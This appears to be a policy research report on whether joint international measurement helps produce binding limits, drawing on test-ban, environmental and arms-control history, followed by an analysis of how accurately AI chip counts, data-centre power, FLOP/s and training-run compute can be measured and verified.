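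The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in October 1999. By then the Arlington centre had been publishing daily bulletins for almost five years. According to Corden (2013), some senators doubted that the United States could detect cheating, while others doubted that its weapons would stay reliable without tests. Better monitoring could address only the first concern. The United States still did not ratify the treaty after a committee of the US National Research Council found in 2012 that monitoring had improved greatly. Even if a state hid a test in an underground cavity, the treaty's network and other open networks would have more than a 10% chance of detecting it unless it was below one kiloton.

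China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States have not ratified the test-ban treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty now lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still lists it as "not in force".

A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the network in the meantime. The plan calls for 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories, and the commission had certified 303 of them by November 2021. In September 2025 Console reported a data flow of 36 gigabytes a day, about 3,000 times the average that national offices sent during the 1991 trial. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

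But the commission can only monitor from a distance. If its data point to a possible test, governments cannot use the treaty's on-site inspections to investigate until the treaty enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* argues that governments should consider making the network's future independent of the treaty's to protect their investment, although it calls this undesirable and politically damaging.

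## Does joint measurement bring about agreement, or do states measure once they want to agree?

Political will and joint measurement often appear together, so it is hard to tell which one produces a limit. Scandinavian data helped overcome British doubts about acid rain, but seismologists from East and West worked together for ten years before a new Soviet leader changed his government's position. If measurement brings about agreement, an early count of AI chips would make a limit on compute more likely, but if governments measure together only when they already want a deal, the count would mostly be a sign that one was coming.

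The argument that measurement brings about agreement makes three claims:

- Governments that measure something together argue less about the facts.
- Once they accept the facts, some governments see their own interests differently.
- Because of that change, they accept a limit they would otherwise have rejected.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that joint work settles facts, a researcher would compare governments' estimates of the same quantity before and after it. To show that facts change interests, she would have to find a government that changed its position after seeing the results, and rule out other reasons for the change, such as an election or a cheaper technology. To show that this change made a limit possible, she would have to compare similar problems that nobody measured jointly, including some where talks failed.

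Acid rain is good evidence that joint measurement can settle disputes about facts, but weaker evidence that it changes what states see as their interests. Britain stayed out of the first sulphur limit even after the data had resolved its scientific objection. West Germany changed sides when its newspapers reported that forests at home were dying.

### Experts who share beliefs

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how experts change what governments want. In *Introduction: epistemic communities and international policy coordination*, Haas (1992) argues that governments facing a complex technical problem are often unsure where their interests lie, so they ask specialists. He calls a network of such specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for testing claims, and a policy goal. Its members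 explain causes and effects to governments, help them identify their interests, and suggest policies and points to negotiate. Rival governments that consult members of the same network will receive similar advice.

A joint monitoring body is not necessarily an epistemic community. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 relied on the same physics, but they did not all want a test ban.

Haas based much of his theory on the Mediterranean. Coastal states adopted an action plan against pollution in 1975 and a general convention in 1976, with help from the UN Environment Programme. The programme gave equipment and training to national laboratories, and more than 80 laboratories in 16 countries took part in joint monitoring. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, found that this cooperation strengthened a group of experts, who then steered their governments towards new goals. Governments followed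 the agreed policies most closely where the experts had gained most influence. Algeria's government, for example, at first saw pollution control as a threat to its industry but later supported it. In 1980 the coastal states agreed on a protocol covering pollution from land, which is much more expensive to control than oil dumped by ships.

Haas's study is some of the best evidence that experts can change a government's view of its interests, because it compares governments in which experts had more and less influence. But governments that already cared about pollution may have been more willing to give these experts influence. The states had also agreed on a plan and a convention before the experts became influential, so the study better explains how limited cooperation deepened than how it began.

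Haas's article opened a 1992 issue of International Organization in which other scholars applied the idea to nuclear arms control, whaling and CFCs. Whaling fits the idea poorly. M. J. Peterson describes how whale biologists competed for influence with the industry and later with environmental campaigners, and their shared knowledge did not give them control of policy.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

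Governments ignore a lot of good science. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) explains this by how audiences judge an assessment. To influence them, it has to seem salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (based on methods and people they trust) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their concerns). *Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, 2006) reached the same conclusion by comparing assessments of several global problems.

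The organisers of an assessment influence all three judgments when they decide who takes part, how to frame the problem and what to cover, and improving one may worsen another. If every government nominates experts, more governments will probably think the process is fair, but the report may come too late for the decision it was meant to inform. Scientists may also trust the report less if the nominees seem to represent their governments.

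A dispute over greenhouse gases shows how governments can reject a count as unfair even when much of the data is sound. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked Brazil, China and India among the five largest net emitters. It calculated net emissions by giving each country credit for part of the gases that oceans and forests absorb. It divided this credit in proportion to emissions, so the largest emitters received the most. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that the credit should instead depend on population, which by their calculation reduced India's net emissions to almost nothing. They also challenged some of the institute's data, but much of the disagreement was about who should get credit for a shared resource.

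A count of AI chips would raise a similar problem. If an American company owns a data centre in the Gulf, inspectors could count every chip correctly and still disagree about whether the chips belong in the American total.

These three qualities are easier to recognise afterwards than to use to test cause and effect. They describe what an audience thinks, and a government that dislikes a result has a reason to call it unreliable or unfair. When Soviet negotiators refused in 1959 to discuss new American data on underground tests, they may have doubted the data, objected to how the Americans presented it, or wanted to avoid its consequences.

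### Knowing how much, and knowing who suffers

Political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that the type of knowledge matters for agreement. In research published in 2003 and 2006, he distinguished knowledge of a problem's extent from knowledge of its causes and consequences, especially consequences that cross borders. He compared ozone depletion and acid rain, on which governments agreed to binding limits, with deforestation and the decline of coral reefs, on which they did not.

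The forest and ozone negotiations suggest that knowing how large a problem is matters less to governments than knowing that it crosses borders. FAO had surveyed the world's forests for decades, and nobody seriously doubted that tropical forests were shrinking. But scientists could say much less about how felling trees in one country harmed people in another, and in 1992 governments adopted only a non-binding statement of principles on forests. They limited CFCs while the extent of the ozone loss was still in dispute, but they knew that CFCs released anywhere could harm people everywhere.

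This makes sense given governments' interests. A government losing its own forest can protect it without a treaty, and has little reason to bind other governments unless their felling also harms its people. A government that knows about harm across borders can see what it could gain from limiting others.

Joint monitoring does not always lead to limits. Scientists set up the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network in the mid-1990s, and it still reports on the state of reefs worldwide, but governments have not followed it with a binding treaty on reefs.

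Four cases cannot settle the question, and these differ in other ways. Malaysia and other timber exporters defended their right to use their own forests, and would probably have resisted a treaty whatever scientists had found. But Dimitrov's comparison is still a warning for AI, because a chip count measures extent. It would show how much computing power each country has, but not how its use in one country endangers people in another. Researchers would have to establish that separately.

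### What the statistics show

Miles, Underdal and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, compared 14 international regimes, including those for acid rain, ozone, whaling and nuclear non-proliferation. A regime is a set of rules and institutions that states create to manage a problem. They split the regimes into parts or periods to get 44 cases, and had enough data to analyse 37. They estimated how much each regime had changed behaviour compared with what would have happened without it.

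They called a problem malign if it set states' interests strongly against each other. When capable institutions dealt with a fairly well understood problem that was not malign, the probability of a significant improvement in behaviour was 95%. When weak institutions dealt with a poorly understood, malign problem, it was about 11%. Institutions, interests and knowledge all differ between the two situations, so the comparison does not show how much knowledge contributed.

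In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) tried to separate these factors. They compared the 2002 data with a database of 23 regimes that experts had divided into 92 parts. Underdal and Young had each helped lead one of the two projects, so they were partly checking their own work. The table shows the correlation between a regime's success and its contribution to knowledge, controlling for one other factor at a time. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

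| Data | Measure of success | Average correlation with the regime's contribution to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 regimes | Change in behaviour | 0.59 |
| 14 regimes | Solving the problem | 0.27 |
| 23 regimes | Compliance with rules | 0.28 |
| 23 regimes | Improvement in the problem | 0.22 |

All four correlations are positive, but only the one with behaviour is strong. When the researchers controlled for several factors in the larger database, including how demanding the rules were, the relationship with improvement in the problem fell to nearly zero. How well people understood the problem still mattered for compliance. This suggests that a good understanding helps, whether or not the regime produced it.

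Breitmeier and his co-authors also looked for combinations of conditions associated with success. All but one of the successful combinations included good knowledge of the problem, though regimes could also fail with good knowledge. For malign problems in the smaller data set, good knowledge was associated with changed behaviour if the supporters of action were more powerful than its opponents or if the institutions were strong. A regime needed all three to come close to solving the problem. They had only about 20 malign cases, so they offered the combinations as leads for further research.

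AI compute is probably a malign problem in this sense, because the United States and China each want an advantage over the other. On this evidence, a joint count could help them only if powerful states also wanted a limit or had strong institutions to work through.

More fundamentally, both data sets contain only regimes that states had already created by binding agreement, so they leave out the failed attempt at a forest treaty. They can show whether knowledge helps a regime work, but not whether it helps create one.

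### When willing states create the bodies

If governments set up joint monitoring mainly when they already expect to agree, the bodies would have an impressive record even if they had no effect. As an invented example, suppose governments face 100 problems and are willing to accept a limit on 40. They create a joint body for 30 of those 40 but for only 6 of the other 60, and the bodies don't affect the outcome in either group.

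| | Problems with a joint body | Limits agreed | Problems without one | Limits agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing governments | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Unwilling governments | 6 | 1 (17%) | 54 | 9 (17%) |
| All problems | 36 | 22 (61%) | 64 | 16 (25%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that joint bodies more than doubled the chance of a limit. To avoid this mistake, she would have to measure governments' willingness to agree before the body existed, which they rarely reveal. Governments may also create a scientific body to postpone a limit, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

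George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Breitmeier and colleagues found that this could not explain the pattern in the larger database, where regimes with more demanding rules had better compliance. Their finding weakens the most cynical view of treaties but does not explain why the states agreed in the first place.

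The best way around the selection problem is to look at measurements that began for reasons other than preparing a limit, such as the British Antarctic Survey's ozone readings and the farmland study that revealed acid rain. Both changed what governments discussed, and they are the strongest evidence that measurement can have an effect of its own. But scientists ran them as ordinary research, without a joint body of rival states, so they are better evidence for measuring early than for any particular institution.

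### Limits without joint measurement

Some governments have agreed on limits without first measuring anything together. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922 that limited the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. Each government already had a good idea of what its rivals owned, because battleships took years to build in large shipyards and navies published lists of them.

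The negotiators still had to agree how to measure their fleets. The treaty defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when fully equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. American and Japanese experts also disagreed about existing strength, partly over how to count unfinished ships. Japan wanted 70% of the American total and accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Japanese telegrams showing that Japan would settle for 60%. This helped the American negotiators more than a joint survey of the Japanese fleet would have.

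The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a race in battleships, but it limited only the size of individual cruisers, not their number, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead. Italy also built cruisers well above the 10,000 tons allowed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without a joint count. Two agreements of May 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. To check compliance, each side relied on its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. During the talks, the negotiators used American figures for Soviet forces, and a Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss such details in front of his civilian colleagues.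 The two governments did not exchange official figures for their own forces until the next agreement, in 1979.

The United States and the Soviet Union counted launchers because satellites could show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides added warheads throughout the freeze. A joint body might have persuaded them to count something more useful, but the Soviet government of 1972 was very unlikely to let foreigners look inside its missiles.

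Arms control fits Haas's theory better than it fits the argument for joint measurement. In the 1992 journal issue, Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists developed the idea of arms control and that it spread to their Soviet counterparts. If he is right, shared ideas helped produce a limit even though the two sides had no shared data.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons without a joint count or any system of verification. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention shows that states can easily ban something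 without measuring it, but may then know little about what the others are doing.

### A nuclear agency and a climate panel

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest precedent for creating a technical body before a limit. It began work in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons. The agency promoted civilian nuclear power and checked that states receiving help did not use it for weapons. It adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, so by 1968 it had several years of experience checking records of nuclear material and visiting sites. The treaty could then simply require states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections.

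But the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty because it would stop more countries, West Germany in particular, from acquiring the bomb, and the agency did not create that wish. The agency also checked whether states kept promises they had already made, which is verification more than monitoring. It gave the treaty a working inspectorate from the start, but mostly inspecting sites that governments had declared was a serious weakness. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

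Climate change has had the opposite history, with strong science but weak limits. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. The panel assesses the science but does not do monitoring. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, so they cannot easily object that they had no say in it. The first report, in 1990, helped prepare the climate convention of 1992. The second, in 1995, found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and two years later industrialised countries agreed on binding targets in Kyoto.

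In July 1997, before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for rich countries without requiring action from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was about who should act and who should pay, which the panel could not decide. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. By 2023, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990. The panel may have made the existing agreements possible, and emissions might have been higher without it, but agreement on the science did not lead to adequate cuts.

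### Which disputes measurement can settle

States agreed to arms limits in 1922 and 1972 without joint measurement, and the records on climate and coral reefs show that measurement alone is not enough to bring about agreement. It helps most when governments would gain from a limit but disagree about a fact that determines whether they would. For example, the Scandinavians and the British disagreed about where sulphur went, which scientists could find out. Measurement can also show governments whether they would detect cheating, provided they are willing to allow inspection.

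Joint measurement does much less to settle disputes about shares. An accurate count can give every state the same starting figures, but it cannot show that Japan deserved 60% of the American tonnage or how much India should be allowed to emit. It may make bargaining harder, because governments that were unsure of their position now know exactly what they would give up under a proposal. And if a government's real objection is to foreign inspectors, as Khrushchev's was, more measurement would mean more of the inspections it wants to avoid.

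Governments arguing over AI compute would have disputes of all these kinds. A joint count could settle how many chips each country has, and might calm fears that a rival has far more than it admits. It would not show whether large training runs are dangerous enough to limit, or how much compute China should have relative to the United States. The history gives more support to the practical case for starting early. The nuclear inspectors and the seismologists had working methods ready by the time governments wanted a treaty, and a body that had counted chips for several years could also have its methods ready.

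## What can be measured about AI compute today, and how accurately?

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips the big designers have sold, usually to within a factor of about 1.5. They know much less about where the chips are, and very little about what the chips are computing. Inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips almost exactly, so the accuracy of a joint count would depend mainly on how much access governments and companies allowed.

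A joint body could report five quantities, running from the chip factory to the finished AI model.

| Quantity | Who has the data | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Chip designers, factories and memory suppliers | Company revenue, remarks to investors, customs records |
| Chips installed, by place and owner | Data-centre owners and cloud companies | Company announcements and some official filings |
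| Data-centre power | Owners and electricity suppliers | Permits, grid connections, cooling equipment in satellite images |
| Total FLOP/s | Owners, who know which chips they have | An estimate from published chip specifications |
| FLOP spent on one training run | The developer, and partly the cloud company that rents out the chips | Very little, unless the developer publishes it |

### Chips made and sold

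Chip designers know how many chips they have sold but do not consistently publish the numbers, so analysts for Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, mostly estimate them from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI attributes $102.3 billion of it to computing hardware for the financial year that ended in January 2025. The analysts divide this amount among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divide each model's share by its estimated price.

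If we assume for simplicity that all this revenue came from one chip model, Nvidia would have sold 3.4 million chips at $30,000 each, or 4.1 million at $25,000. Underestimating the price by a sixth would therefore overstate the count by about a fifth.

Most of Epoch AI's chip estimates have a 90% confidence interval from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it. Its analysts are most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. The estimates cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and do not subtract retired chips. They also include chips from the time of delivery, which may be before the owner installs them.

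Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses this method to estimate that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026.

Analysts can check chip sales estimates against component production. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to convert chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that went into them. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and suppliers shipped 80 million stacks in a year, designers cannot have built more than 10 million chips from that year's supply. A joint body could ask the few memory makers for exact figures and use them to calculate the maximum number of chips built, without relying on the chip designers' reports.

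Even a small percentage error in a world total can matter for a treaty. One per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips is 200,000, as many as the largest known AI cluster had in March 2025.

### Clusters and countries

Sales figures do not show where the chips went. The most detailed public attempt to find out is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which draws on company announcements, news reports and existing lists of supercomputers. It includes systems that stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time they opened. It identifies about 500 such systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025.

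The list captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, according to a comparison with estimates of chip production and sales. Coverage was uneven across companies and types of chip. The list included 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of the capacity of Amazon's cloud business and none of Apple's. It included at least a fifth of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China.

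In this sample, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in March 2025 and China 15%. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, gave the same figures in its first report in July 2026, with 10% for the rest of the world. These shares are for the 500 largest known clusters. The panel took them from the study by Pilz and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm that study's results. The panel has American, Chinese and Russian members, but its mandate is to assess existing research, and for this question it had to rely on a list that researchers at Western institutes had compiled from public sources.

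Limiting the count to known systems leaves out 80 to 90% of the capacity. Companies never announced some of the missing systems, and others are too small for their owners to publicise. Chinese companies may also withhold information to avoid the attention of American regulators, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in cluster data of this kind as lower bounds. The panel's executive summary and UN News (2026) both drop the word "known" and refer to the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, which makes a list of the systems researchers managed to find sound like a complete ranking.

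The countries' shares could still be about right, since they would be correct if the researchers missed the same proportion of systems everywhere, even though the totals were far too low. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese figures with a market-research estimate of China's total and found that they had captured 10 to 20% there too, which is reassuring but leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose they found 15% of the capacity in every other country. China's true share would then be 21% if they found only 10% of its capacity, or 12% if they found 20%.

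Since October 2026 Epoch has published a newer estimate based on customs records and domestic production, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves 18% for the rest of the world, compared with 10% in the study of clusters. The two estimates were unlikely to match exactly, because they cover different periods and the study of clusters counts only large systems. Both show the United States with by far the largest share, but their figures for China differ by a third.

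Customs records omit chips that cross a border undeclared. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024.

Knowing where every chip is would not be enough to work out how much compute a country has, because a chip may be located in one country, owned in a second and used from a third. Epoch AI notes in its ownership data that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. Chinese customers can also rent compute in data centres outside China, which American export rules generally permit, and Epoch AI leaves this out of its estimate of smuggled chips. Public data on users are the most limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers five developers, none of them Chinese, and estimates their compute from power disclosures, financial filings and other analysts' work.

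### Power

Electricity is one of the few things about a data centre that outsiders can estimate without the owner's help. Pilz and colleagues calculate a site's peak power like this:

peak power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the other equipment in the servers and the network. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The calculation uses a PUE of 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025, so cooling and other losses add a tenth to that equipment's electricity use.

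An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.56 kilowatts once everything else is included. At that rate, 200,000 of them need about 313 megawatts, which is close to the 300 megawatts that Pilz et al. give for Colossus, xAI's cluster of about that size.

An inspector can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the number of chips from power use. A site that draws 300 megawatts at its peak could run about 192,000 H100s. But the estimate depends on assumptions that an outsider may get wrong. For supercomputers where the researchers knew both figures, peak power averaged 1.5 times mean power. An analyst who mistook this site's mean power of 200 megawatts for its peak would estimate 128,000 chips, a third too few.

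An analyst estimating a site's computing power from its electricity supply also has to know which chips it uses. Computing power per watt in leading AI supercomputers has grown by about 34% a year, so two sites with the same supply can differ greatly in speed if one opened three years after the other. Some of the electricity may also go to computing unrelated to AI.

Similar confusion affects world totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of the world's AI hardware at over 10 gigawatts. Power figures in the sales database cover only the chips, and Epoch AI warns that whole data centres typically need about twice as much. A monitoring body that published totals in gigawatts would have to say whether they covered only the chips or whole data centres.

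### Total FLOP/s

Analysts calculate the total computing speed of a cluster or a country by multiplying the number of each type of chip by its peak speed and adding up the results. But a chip has several peak speeds, because it can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits) and works faster but less precisely with fewer bits. Developers have mostly used 16-bit numbers for training in recent years and seem to be moving to 8-bit ones.

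The choice of number format can change the measured balance between countries. In the 2025 sample, American systems had a combined speed of 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and Chinese systems 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of nearly five to one. Pilz and colleagues also converted each system to H100-equivalents using the fastest format its chips support. By that measure the United States had 850,000 and China 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The gap is probably wider because more of the Chinese systems used chips without a fast 8-bit mode. Even if both sides agreed on the chip counts, their negotiators would have reason to prefer the format that suited them.

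Peak speed also comes from the manufacturer's specifications, and chips may fall short of it by different amounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but this comparison uses only rated FLOP/s.

Memory and the links between chips often matter more than computing speed for running finished models. An Epoch AI index that accounts for them shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A monitoring body that reported only computing speed, in FLOP/s, would have missed much of that growth.

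### The size of one training run

The compute that goes into a training run depends on four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips achieve 35% of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

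An outsider would not know all these numbers. The table shows the result if the chip count could be 20% higher or lower, and if utilisation could be anywhere from 25% to 45%.

| What is uncertain | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count only (80,000 to 120,000) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation only (25% to 45%) | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Both | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

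When the chip count and utilisation are both uncertain, the highest estimate is 2.7 times the lowest. Utilisation contributes more to the error than the chip count and is harder to observe. It depends on the developer's software and on how often the run stops for repairs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating utilisation from the outside among the problems researchers still have to solve.

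Whether this error matters depends on the threshold. Every figure in the table is above 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could safely conclude that the run passed the threshold in California's law. If the threshold were 3 × 10²⁶, an outsider could not tell from the same evidence whether the run had passed it.

The number format could add a larger error than either of these. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so at the same utilisation the run would come to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers usually don't disclose which format they used. The calculation also assumes that every chip worked only on this job for the full 90 days.

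The developer can calculate the total in another way, without knowing the utilisation. A standard approximation is six operations for each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens, takes:

6 × 10¹² × 4.5 × 10¹³ = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The approximation works for models that use all their parameters for every token, and needs adjusting for others. An inspector with both sets of figures could compare them. If the developer reported a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the cluster in the example, the chips would have averaged just 13% of their peak speed over the 90 days. The inspector could then ask why the figure was so low. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a long breakdown or a second job on the same chips.

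### Five ways to count chips

A joint body would have to combine several methods, because each has different gaps.

| Method | Readiness | Likely error | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | In use now | About 1.5 times in either direction from public data, and much less from company books | None for public data, otherwise company accounts |
| Satellite images and power data | In use now | A third or more if the analyst misjudges power use or chip type | None for images, the owner's or supplier's help for meter readings |
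| Declarations by owners | Possible once states agree on a form | Small if honest, unlimited if false | The owner's cooperation |
| Visits to count chips | Possible now | Very small inside the building, no information about other sites | Entry to the data centre |
| Location checks built into chips | Needs better chip security | Hundreds of kilometres or more | New or modified chips that can answer a signal |

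The error estimates are rough because states have never run an international count of AI chips. The figure for public sales data is Epoch's own, and the one for power follows from the example above. The others are judgments about how the methods work.

Satellite images are the least intrusive method and probably the weakest by itself. Analysts can see a large building, its electrical substation and its cooling units, and estimate how much heat the site could remove, but they cannot see what is in the racks. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a monitoring body should concentrate on following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be difficult to detect. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas many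 buildings could house them.

Visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. As Scher and Thiergart describe them, inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They would not have to examine every one. A hall with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If 5% of the entries in the owner's register were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false entry with a probability of:

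1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A team could check the register of a very large site in a few days by sampling. It would need a larger sample to find rarer errors, and no sample could reveal chips in a building the owner had never declared.

Location checks built into chips would not need regular visits. A server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Network delays can only make the chip look further away than it is, so each measurement gives only a maximum distance.

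This method could often show which region a chip is in, but perhaps not which side of a border it is on. It also depends on keeping secret the digital key that the chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who obtained the key could answer from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method. Millions of existing chips would also need an added processor or some other form of monitoring.

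The methods are most useful together. If factories made 20 million chips and inspectors found 18 million, the body would know that 2 million were missing from its count. Some of these would be in warehouses, broken or in small offices. But this comparison works only if the production figure is accurate. If that figure could be off by 10%, the missing chips might not exist, or there might be enough of them to fill twenty clusters of 100,000. The factories' exact records would therefore help a joint body more than better satellite images.

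### Why use is harder to measure than chips

A chip is a physical object with a serial number, so an inspector who misses it today can count it tomorrow. But once a computation has finished, an inspector cannot tell what the chips were doing unless someone kept a record. That record is much more sensitive than a chip count, because it may reveal a developer's methods or a customer's data.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the declared computations were what the owner claims and that nobody carried out large undeclared ones, in either known or hidden data centres. For known data centres, one approach is compute accounting, in which the owner accounts for every chip's time and shows that too little is left over for a forbidden training run.

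The cluster in the earlier example runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ at the chips' theoretical full speed. The owner could therefore rule out a 16-bit training run of 10²⁶ FLOP during the unconfirmed time, but not one of 10²⁵. Three such data centres together would have enough unconfirmed time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed.

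Confirming the other 95% is the difficult part. Inspectors could repeat a small, randomly chosen piece of a declared computation and see whether they got the same result. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Devices attached to the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with the declared job, and inspectors could use power meters to check that the declared jobs add up to the expected total. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some versions of these devices to existing chips, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until there has been much more research and testing.

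Power readings alone probably would not distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart consider classification by power use difficult because a state hiding a training run would have a reason to make it look like something else.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff require little new technology and could start sooner. People who work in a data centre may know what it is computing even when no instrument can show it. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well either method would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

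Governments could avoid part of the problem by making the hardware poorly suited to training. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of chips answering a user's question in text exchanges little data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest joining chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would then check visible cables and switches instead of reading anyone's code. However, the owner could no longer use those chips even for large training runs that the rules allowed.

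### Which limits each measurement could support

A limit is easier to monitor if it applies to something that inspectors can count directly.

| Measurement | Limit it could support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | A ceiling on production or on a country's purchases | Buyers may resell or move the chips |
| Chips installed | A ceiling for each site, owner or country | Undeclared sites |
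| Data-centre power | A ceiling on a site's electricity supply | Newer chips do more with each watt |
| Total FLOP/s | A ceiling on national capacity | States must agree how to compare chips |
| FLOP per training run | A ceiling on the size of a run | Inspectors need evidence of past use |

Inspectors can also use chip counts to identify sites too small to break a ceiling on training runs. In 90 days, a chip with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can perform at most 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 13,000 such chips at full speed, and more in practice. Inspectors enforcing a 10²⁶ ceiling could therefore ignore a site with 2,000 of these chips and concentrate on larger ones.

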